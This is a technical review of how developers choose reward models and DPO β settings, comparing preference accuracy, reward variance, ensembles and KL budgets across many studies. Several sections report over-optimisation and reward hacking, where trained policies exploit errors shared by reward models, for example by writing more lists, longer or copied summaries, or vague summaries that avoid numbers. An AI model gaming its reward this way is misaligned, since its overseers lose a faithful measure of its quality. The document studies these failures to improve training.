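Developers mostly compare reward models by preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. But they need to know how good a policy each reward model will produce.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of a policy optimised against it. Human raters can't score every response of every policy, so the researchers used a gold reward model, a learned model that stands in for human judgement. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. They used each of the ten in turn as the gold model and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they optimised a policy against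 the candidate and compared its gain in gold reward with the gain from optimising against the gold model.

More accurate candidate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But candidates with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policies by quality and averaged the reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate's policy. For PPO the average was 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always came second.

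These correlations probably overstate how useful accuracy is for choosing between reward models. Flipping labels makes some reward models much worse than others, whereas a developer usually compares checkpoints and seeds trained on the same labels. This narrower range of candidates should lower the correlation, as with the shortlists of image classifiers.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose that the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed, with variances σ_r² and σ². Selecting responses with a high learned reward then also selects responses with a lot of favourable noise. On average, the share of any gain in learned reward that is also a gain in true reward is

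s = σ_r² / ( σ_r² + σ² )

This is the regressional Goodhart effect, named after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically how s depends on accuracy a, but a standard result on pairs of normal variables gives the answer exactly:

s = sin²( π · (a − ½) )

A reward model with 65% accuracy has s = 0.21, one with 75% has s = 0.50, and one with 85% has s = 0.79. If the true reward has a standard deviation of one, best-of-16 sampling with the 75% model raises the average learned reward by 2.5 and the average true reward by 1.25. A developer who watches only the learned reward will think the policy has improved twice as much as it has.

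Under these assumptions the true reward never falls, and a developer needs to know only the accuracy. In some of Wen and colleagues' experiments the gold reward did not fall as n grew. But with a different gold model it fell for nearly all the candidates, even when their accuracy was similar. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the errors must have been more systematic, such as overrating one kind of response.

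The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. For PPO, it predicted best when the pairs combined a high-ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-n sampling, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further and soon stops it from producing poor responses. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, raising the rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Drawing the test responses from the policy being optimised did not consistently help.

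### Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses. Training with policy gradient methods, such as PPO, also depends on how far apart the responses' scores are. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a policy produces three responses equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | True reward | Model A | Model B |
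|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B swaps the two lower responses, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest version of policy gradient, each response has its own adjustable score. The score changes in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the first small step, model B raises the expected true reward 26 times as fast as model A, because model B gives the good response a much higher reward than the other two.

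Multiplying all of model A's rewards by 25 would fix this, unless most of its reward range already separates responses the policy almost never writes. In that case, rescaling to a common range leaves the rewards of the three likely responses as close together as before.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the current policy's responses, and it is about 0.0003 for model A and 0.19 for model B. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this lower limit. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

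They then tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and pairs of the policy's own responses. A gold reward model labelled both kinds of pairs.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses (%) | 63.0 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
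| Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | 66.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 58.7 |
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

A developer who validated on the public dataset would keep the reward model in the last column, which is the worst of the five at judging the policy's responses, the ones it will have to score. Accuracy on the dataset is the easiest for a developer to measure, but it ranks these five models in nearly the reverse order of accuracy on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

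Across the reward models tested, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on the dataset had a correlation of −0.51. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the set included an artificial reward model that was perfectly accurate but whose scores had been squeezed together. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

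A reward model's variance mostly affects how fast a policy improves early in training. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the learned reward models than for those trained on the gold model, and could start to fall. A high-variance reward model with poor accuracy is therefore also a bad choice. One public reward model produced the highest variance for every policy tested and the largest gain in its own score, but that gain did not carry over to the gold reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

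### Benchmarks and checkpoints since 2025

The largest comparison found the most favorable result for accuracy as a predictor of performance under best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on how often they picked the one correct response out of four, using mostly new prompts written by people. It then used each model for best-of-16 sampling on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these tests. This seems a fair result for a pool of reward models that ranged from weak to excellent and a method that moves the policy by less than two units of KL divergence.

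The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Across 17 reward models, low scores roughly identified the worst ones, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model over a range of settings. This would hide any later decline, so the reward models may differ more than these results suggest.

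Benchmark accuracy does not measure how well a reward model fits the policy it will train. Malik and colleagues also found that the final policy was much worse when the reward model and the policy descended from different post-trained models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy at all. They therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

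Other benchmarks have been worse at predicting downstream performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results for its own benchmark, and at most 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. These coefficients are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six models were ranked, so they could easily be due to chance.

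The link is weak partly because some errors do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that a response loses probability during training if its reward is below the policy's current average. If a reward model wrongly ranks a bad response above a good one but puts both below that average, the mistake does little to promote the bad response. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave that response −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one.

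They used this to build a measure of accuracy that doesn't count an error if all the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average. With 13 reward models and four small language models, the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version they tried, and was sometimes negative.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct test of checkpoint selection. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. Raychev et al. saved several checkpoints while training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it answers, then used them to train policies for creative writing. The judge's validation accuracy rose throughout training, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and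 82.3% after 300. But the 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy than the 300-step one, so choosing the most accurate checkpoint would have been a mistake.

This result comes from one training run and one pair of neighbouring checkpoints, so it shows that the two criteria can lead to different choices, but not how often they do. The same study made a broader comparison between judges that reason before answering and judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size tested, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

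The gold model that ranked these policies was a direct judge from the same model family, so it may have been biased towards policies trained by direct judges. When a different judge compared the policies on 80 prompts, it preferred those trained by direct judges only 52.5% of the time, which is too close to 50% to settle which policies were better. Highly rated policies could also behave oddly. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy's best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

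On this evidence, validation accuracy is useful for discarding weak reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n sampling, but it is a poor way to choose among good reward models for training a policy.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

The studies so far compared reward models that differed in data, size or training method. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts, an assistant's responses in a dialogue, and whether news summaries were consistent with their sources. The researchers used the validation set to pick the checkpoint from each run.

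The 25 models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy. Its standard deviation was below one point in eight of the nine combinations of task and size, and 1.2 points in the ninth. The table shows how often two models chose the same response out of 16 written by the policy. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Validation accuracy (standard deviation) | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
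|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, at every size. Those from the same run agreed more often, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that pretraining accounts for most of the variation in how often safeguards fail.

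Two models could make different choices that are equally good, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that either is wrong. But the scores suggest that the disagreement often matters. With the largest reward models on summaries, best-of-64 sampling raised the average reward by 2.21 when measured with the same model used to choose the summaries. The gain was 1.96 when measured with other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 with models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when the summaries were scored with models from other pretraining runs.

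As reinforcement learning went on, pairs of reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The policy had become tuned to one reward model's scores, including its errors.

### What an ensemble fixes

If validation can't separate 25 reward models, a developer can use several at once instead of picking one arbitrarily. An ensemble scores each response with all its members and combines the results. The scores must be comparable, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so all of a model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant. This would make the lowest or median score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero.

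Each ensemble here averaged the scores of five reward models, which came either from different pretraining runs or from one pretraining run with different fine-tuning seeds. The win rate is how often the selected response beat one from the SFT policy, according to a larger reward model. On summaries, with best-of-64 sampling and the largest members, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. On dialogue, with best-of-32, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order.

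The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, to judge the responses. It too rated ensembles above single models. The advantage of different pretraining seeds was clear for best-of-n sampling on summaries but not on dialogue. For reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preference data can fail to detect it.

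Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times, and the extra compute did not always raise the final policy's reward much. In reinforcement learning on summaries with the weakest KL penalty, that reward was 1.73 with a single large reward model, 2.36 with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 2.37 with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. With mid-sized reward models, the rewards were 1.43, 1.56 and 2.04, respectively.

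### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. During reinforcement learning, that share rose to roughly 50% for policies trained with three of the five individual reward models, and for the policy trained with the ensemble. When summarizing posts, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its output and copied passages about twice as long from the original. On news, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

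The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and copying, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. The lists are harder to explain, because the data showed no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same data extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy's responses are far from the training examples. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the data.

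A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose that each of m members compares two responses, that its score margin favours the better one by 1 on average, and that its error has variance σ². If the errors of any two members have correlation η, the ensemble's accuracy is

Φ( √( m / ( σ² · (1 + η(m − 1)) ) ) )

With σ = 1, a single member is right 84% of the time. An ensemble of five is right 99% of the time if the members' errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more members cannot raise the accuracy above 92%, which is the accuracy of two members with independent errors.

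That calculation treats the pair of responses as given, but a policy under training can search for responses that the ensemble overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the error that all members share from the error that differs between them. The shared error shifts the ensemble's average, so search can exploit it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training. If the members' errors average out, the expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of one over the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, the policy still converges as members are added, but to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

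### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. They used five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores. The last two are conservative because a low score from one model can pull down a response's combined score. The example below applies the three rules to three made-up responses, with the variance multiplied by one half.

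| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

Between the first two responses, the mean picks the wrong one and both conservative rules pick the right one. No rule avoids the third.

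Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4. When they flipped a quarter of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters, averaging the ensemble's rewards led to over-optimisation, but the conservative rules did not. For their main reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% with clean ones. Under PPO, the conservative rules needed only a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

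The size of the reward models probably explains part of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' results. Coste and colleagues mainly used reward models with 44 million parameters, and small models trained on noisy labels are likely to make many errors that other models don't share, which an ensemble removes. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that conservative rules did slightly better for their smaller reward models on summaries, although overall the plain mean usually did as well as any other rule.

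The larger difference is in what the studies used as ground truth. Coste and colleagues took both their preference labels and their final scores from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. If that model overrates lists, a policy that writes more lists gets a higher gold reward, and the experiment counts this as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human raters and examined the text itself, so they could see errors the reward models shared. The studies by Wen, Razin, Shang and Raychev and their colleagues also rely on a learned gold model. They show that accuracy predicts policy quality poorly even when the gold model defines quality, but they can't show how often the reward models and the gold model are all wrong together.

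### What disagreement can tell a selector

Write the score from member i as the true reward, plus an error b that all members share, plus an error e_i of its own:

r_i = r* + b + e_i

The difference between two members' scores is e_i − e_j. The shared error b cancels, so the members' disagreement carries no information about it, however large it is. When they agree on a response, the developer learns only that their individual errors are similar, which would be the case whether they were all right or had all learned to overrate lists.

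Disagreement is more informative, because two reward models that order a pair of responses differently can't both be correct. If they disagree on a share d of pairs, and one of the two responses is always better, their average error rate is at least d/2. Computing this bound requires no human labels. The largest reward models on summaries chose different best-of-16 responses 60% of the time when their pretraining differed. By the same reasoning, such models must have missed the best response at least 30% of the time on average, unless several responses tied for best. Validation accuracy was almost the same for all 25 models and did not indicate how often their choices would differ.

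Disagreement between ensemble members is useful for selection only if it is measured on responses that the trained policy writes, since the members agree much more on ordinary ones. It is also more useful between models with different pretraining, for the same reason that they make better ensembles. A developer could ask human raters to settle the disputed cases, though this may not be the best use of their time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing new training examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

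Finding the errors that ensemble members share requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A judge trained on other data can provide some, as PaLM 2 did, and so can simple measurements. Comparing how often lists appeared in the policy's responses with the 8% rate in the preference data would have exposed an error that all five members shared.

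## Choosing β in preference training

When a reward contains errors that don't show up in any validation score, β can limit the harm by keeping the policy near the reference model. Developers usually train with several values of β and keep the best run, so the choice of β depends on how they compare runs.

### What a developer sees

Developers who run DPO usually watch the average reward margin, preference accuracy and the validation loss. All three depend on the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which for one validation pair is

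m = β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ]

This is the pair's reward margin, m. Preference accuracy is the fraction of pairs with a positive margin, and the validation loss is the average of −log σ(m) over pairs. Before training, m is zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.693.

Because β multiplies the bracket, the same policy has different losses at different values of β. The table shows this for a policy whose bracket is 4 on a pair it ranks correctly and −4 on a pair it ranks wrongly.

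| β | Size of the margin | Loss, correct pair | Loss, wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.673 | 0.713 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.913 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

The losses of a policy trained at β = 0.01 and another trained at β = 0.1 are on different scales, and so are their average margins. Preference accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on the sign of m, which doesn't change when m is multiplied by a positive number. But accuracy doesn't measure how far the policy has moved, and it covers only the responses in the validation set.

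### A lower loss and a worse policy

Even when β is fixed, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove this with an example of one prompt and three responses, a, b and c. People prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they then prefer a to c about 93% of the time. The table compares two policies, here called P and Q, with the model they started from. The win rate is how often people would prefer the policy's response to one from the starting model.

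| | Starting model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Probability of b | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Probability of c | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Win rate | 50% | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| DPO loss at β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| DPO loss of the same policies at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

At β = 1, P has a lower loss than Q. But P also has a lower win rate and has moved further from the starting model, so it is worse on both things that preference training is meant to balance.

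The mismatch comes mostly from b and c. Q has cut the probability of c to a fortieth of its starting value and left b almost unchanged. At β = 1 this implies a 97% preference for b over c, but the true figure is 60%. The loss heavily penalises this overconfidence, but the win rate does not, because a policy wins more often if it almost never writes the worst response. P wrongly ranks c above b, but less confidently, so the loss penalises it less on that pair.

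The last row of the table applies the DPO formula to the same two policies and shows that the ranking also depends on β. At β = 0.1 the penalty for the overconfidence is smaller, and Q has the lower loss. Selecting by preference accuracy would also favor Q, because it orders all three pairs correctly.

These losses assume that one response in each pair comes from the policy and the other from the starting model, but a developer's validation set usually contains fixed pairs. If each pair contained two different responses from the starting model, the losses at β = 1 would be 0.95 for P and 1.10 for Q, compared with 0.69 for the starting model. A developer who selected by validation loss would then keep the starting model, even though both policies beat it about 70% of the time.

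P and Q differ by only 1.5 points in win rate. Zhang and Ranganath give another example with a much larger gap, but the policy that wins more often has also moved much further from the starting policy, so a developer might reasonably choose either. The examples prove that validation loss can mislead, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### What happens on a real grid

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes on about 259,000 preference pairs released by the Olmo team. They trained every size with the same nine settings, which combined β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 with three learning rates, and with some settings specific to that size. They scored every final model on 1,300 held-out pairs and 11 benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks, in which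 a language model judges the responses. The other seven had fixed answers and tested abilities such as mathematics and common sense.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart in chat quality, so the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO at its best setting scored 176 points above the SFT model, while the worst settings scored below it.

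The researchers then asked how good a model a developer would get by choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Averaged over the five model sizes, regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all 11 benchmarks. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss performed worst on the chat benchmarks.

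The next table shows how well each signal ranked the settings by average score on the 11 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. For loss, a positive value means lower loss went with better scores. In the last two columns, the researchers compared only settings with the same β.

| Parameters | Settings | Validation loss, whole grid | Validation loss, same β | Preference accuracy, same β |
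|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Part of the problem is that losses at different β values are on different scales. For the largest model, holding β fixed raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.67. At 4 billion parameters it made no useful difference, so the loss was a poor guide there even among settings with the same β. Preference accuracy was an excellent guide for the two smallest models and useless for the rest. It was measured on the training pairs, so accuracy on held-out pairs might give different results. The individual correlations are rough because each β had only a few learning rates and each setting had one training seed.

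Validation loss did better in an earlier search by the same team over a wider range, with β up to 1. Its correlation with the 11-benchmark score averaged 0.54, but with chat quality alone still only 0.16. The earlier runs started from differently trained SFT models, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. The difference does fit the pattern among image classifiers, where a score that easily separates good candidates from bad ones may fail to rank the good ones correctly.

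Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing settings by their scores on several chat benchmarks when the goal is conversational quality. The best settings were mostly the same across chat benchmarks but often differed across benchmarks with fixed answers. For every model size except the smallest, two judge models ranked the nine shared settings almost identically on chat, with correlations of at least 0.90. For the smallest, the correlation was −0.27.

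After 30% of training, the ranking of settings by average benchmark score had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking. A developer can therefore save compute by starting runs with many values of β, scoring them early and finishing only the promising ones.

This study examines quality. Its benchmark prompts differ from the preference data, but the researchers did not test whether a behaviour that held on familiar inputs also held on unfamiliar ones. None of the 11 benchmarks tests refusals of harmful requests.

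### Over-optimisation and the stopping point

The main argument for a larger β is that it prevents over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the standard pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised policies against reward models trained on a larger gold model's preferences, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward follows

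gain = d · ( a − b · log d )

where the constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that has moved about 7.4 times as far as the best one has therefore lost everything it gained, whatever the constants are.

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β, and saved four intermediate checkpoints from each run. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose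 and then fell. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to over-optimisation.

With a small β, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. After that, the policy kept moving away from the reference model and its win rate fell. A developer who compares values of β only at the end of training may therefore reject a small β that produced a good model much earlier. The number of steps and β both affect the KL divergence, so it makes sense to choose them together.

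Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between preference accuracy and win rate, so preference accuracy did not reveal the decline. The training loss was similarly uninformative.

The formula above fitted the DPO win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump but don't establish its exact shape. The win rates again measure quality. The test prompts were Reddit posts like those in training, and only the policy's responses changed.

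DPO can also move a policy towards responses that do not appear in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of these two responses by the same factor relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two has the lowest possible loss. So does a policy that gives almost all its probability to the third, unlabelled response, provided the first two remain equally likely.

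No value of β removes this gap, because in DPO β only scales the comparison between responses in the data. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates. The penalty would be β · log 3 for a policy that always gives the third response and zero for the starting policy. The researchers also used DPO to train a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and the network ended up assigning substantial probability to some sequences absent from its training data.

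### How far a policy should move

If too little movement wastes the preference data and too much leads to over-optimisation, the best distance presumably depends on how much data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive this dependence in a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget K, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

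s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The formula combines two limits. The first comes from the budget, because a policy within KL divergence K of one that ignores the rewards can't raise the average reward by more than s·√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. At best, the developer can pick the highest of 2pM normal draws, which on average exceeds the mean by at most s·√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

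Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons should raise it by only 2.3 units. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit errors without increasing the guaranteed gain.

To turn a budget into a value of β, suppose that the learned reward is normally distributed over the reference model's responses, with standard deviation s. The exact solution of the penalised objective then has a KL divergence of s² / (2β²), so a budget K corresponds to

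β = s / √(2K)

Together, the two results suggest that the best β falls very slowly as data accumulate. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million lowers the best β by about 29%. If p is 0.01, the same increase halves it. Under the formula, doubling the scale of the rewards also doubles the β needed for the same budget, which is why a β that works with one reward model may fail with another. The formula describes a fully optimised policy, so it is only a rough guide to DPO, where training normally stops well before full optimisation.

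Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. The highest gold reward the developer could reach grew with √(log M), as predicted (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). This held even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, growth with log M fitted just as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

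The evidence for the budget rule itself is weaker. The main tests measured how high the gold reward could go, rather than the KL divergence at which it peaked. The researchers also selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model instead of training policies. Neither method can produce a KL divergence above about 9, while log M reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset. The theory concerns average quality and does not cover inputs that differ from those in training.

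### Is a larger β safer?

The case for a larger β assumes that the reference model behaves well. Huang, Li and colleagues show how this assumption can fail in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026). They asked language models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. In five model families, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the pretrained model it came from.

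Huang and colleagues then trained an instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B, with DPO for ten passes through the data. The starting checkpoint already made 1,615 confident errors, and one pass of DPO raised that only to 1,630. After eight passes the count was 2,409, and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. A larger β could have prevented at most the later increase, because it would have kept the policy close to a starting checkpoint that already had most of the problem.

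A larger β doesn't give training a stopping point, either. Huang and colleagues point out that the DPO loss always falls as the margin on a pair grows, whatever β is, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. To reach a margin of 3.8, the log-probabilities in the bracket must move apart by 38 at β = 0.1 and by 3.8 at β = 1. A smaller β therefore allows more extreme probabilities at the same loss. When the researchers capped the margin at 3.8 or less, depending on how uncertain the reference model was, the count after eight passes was 1,559 and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. After one pass, the cap had made almost no difference.

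A tight constraint may also change what the policy learns. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in their models' implicit rewards could be predicted from response length. The share was higher with a small KL budget, and they suggest that constrained models rely on simple features, which could cause problems out of distribution. If so, a larger β would make a policy more reliant on a spurious feature. But a constrained policy also changes less overall, so length could account for a larger share of the change without making responses any longer than a weaker constraint would. Rafailov and colleagues did not test these models on a shifted distribution where length was misleading.

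The best β for quality depends on the preference data. Mahadik and colleagues repeated their nine shared settings with UltraFeedback, a different set of preference pairs. By average score on the 11 benchmarks, the best β on the Olmo data was 0.01, the lowest value in the grid, at every model size. On UltraFeedback it was 0.04, the highest β among the nine settings, at every size except the smallest. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other.

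This reversal can't be attributed to β alone, because the best learning rate also changed for the three largest models, and training on UltraFeedback lasted only 469 steps, against 2,031 on the Olmo data. The best values of β were also both at the edge of the range tested, so the true optimum could be outside it. Still, the result shows that a β value from another project should be tested before it is used.

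In reinforcement learning, training failures can hide any effect of β. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with PPO at four values of β on two preference datasets. The numbers are percentage win rates over the starting model.

| Dataset | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| OpenAssistant | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |

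The strongest penalty did worst on both datasets, but weaker penalties showed no steady trend. Across all the variants of reinforcement learning that Zhang and Ranganath tried, how well training had minimised its loss predicted the win rate much better than β did. They therefore suggest running several seeds. A developer who tries each β once may reject a good value because its only run went badly.

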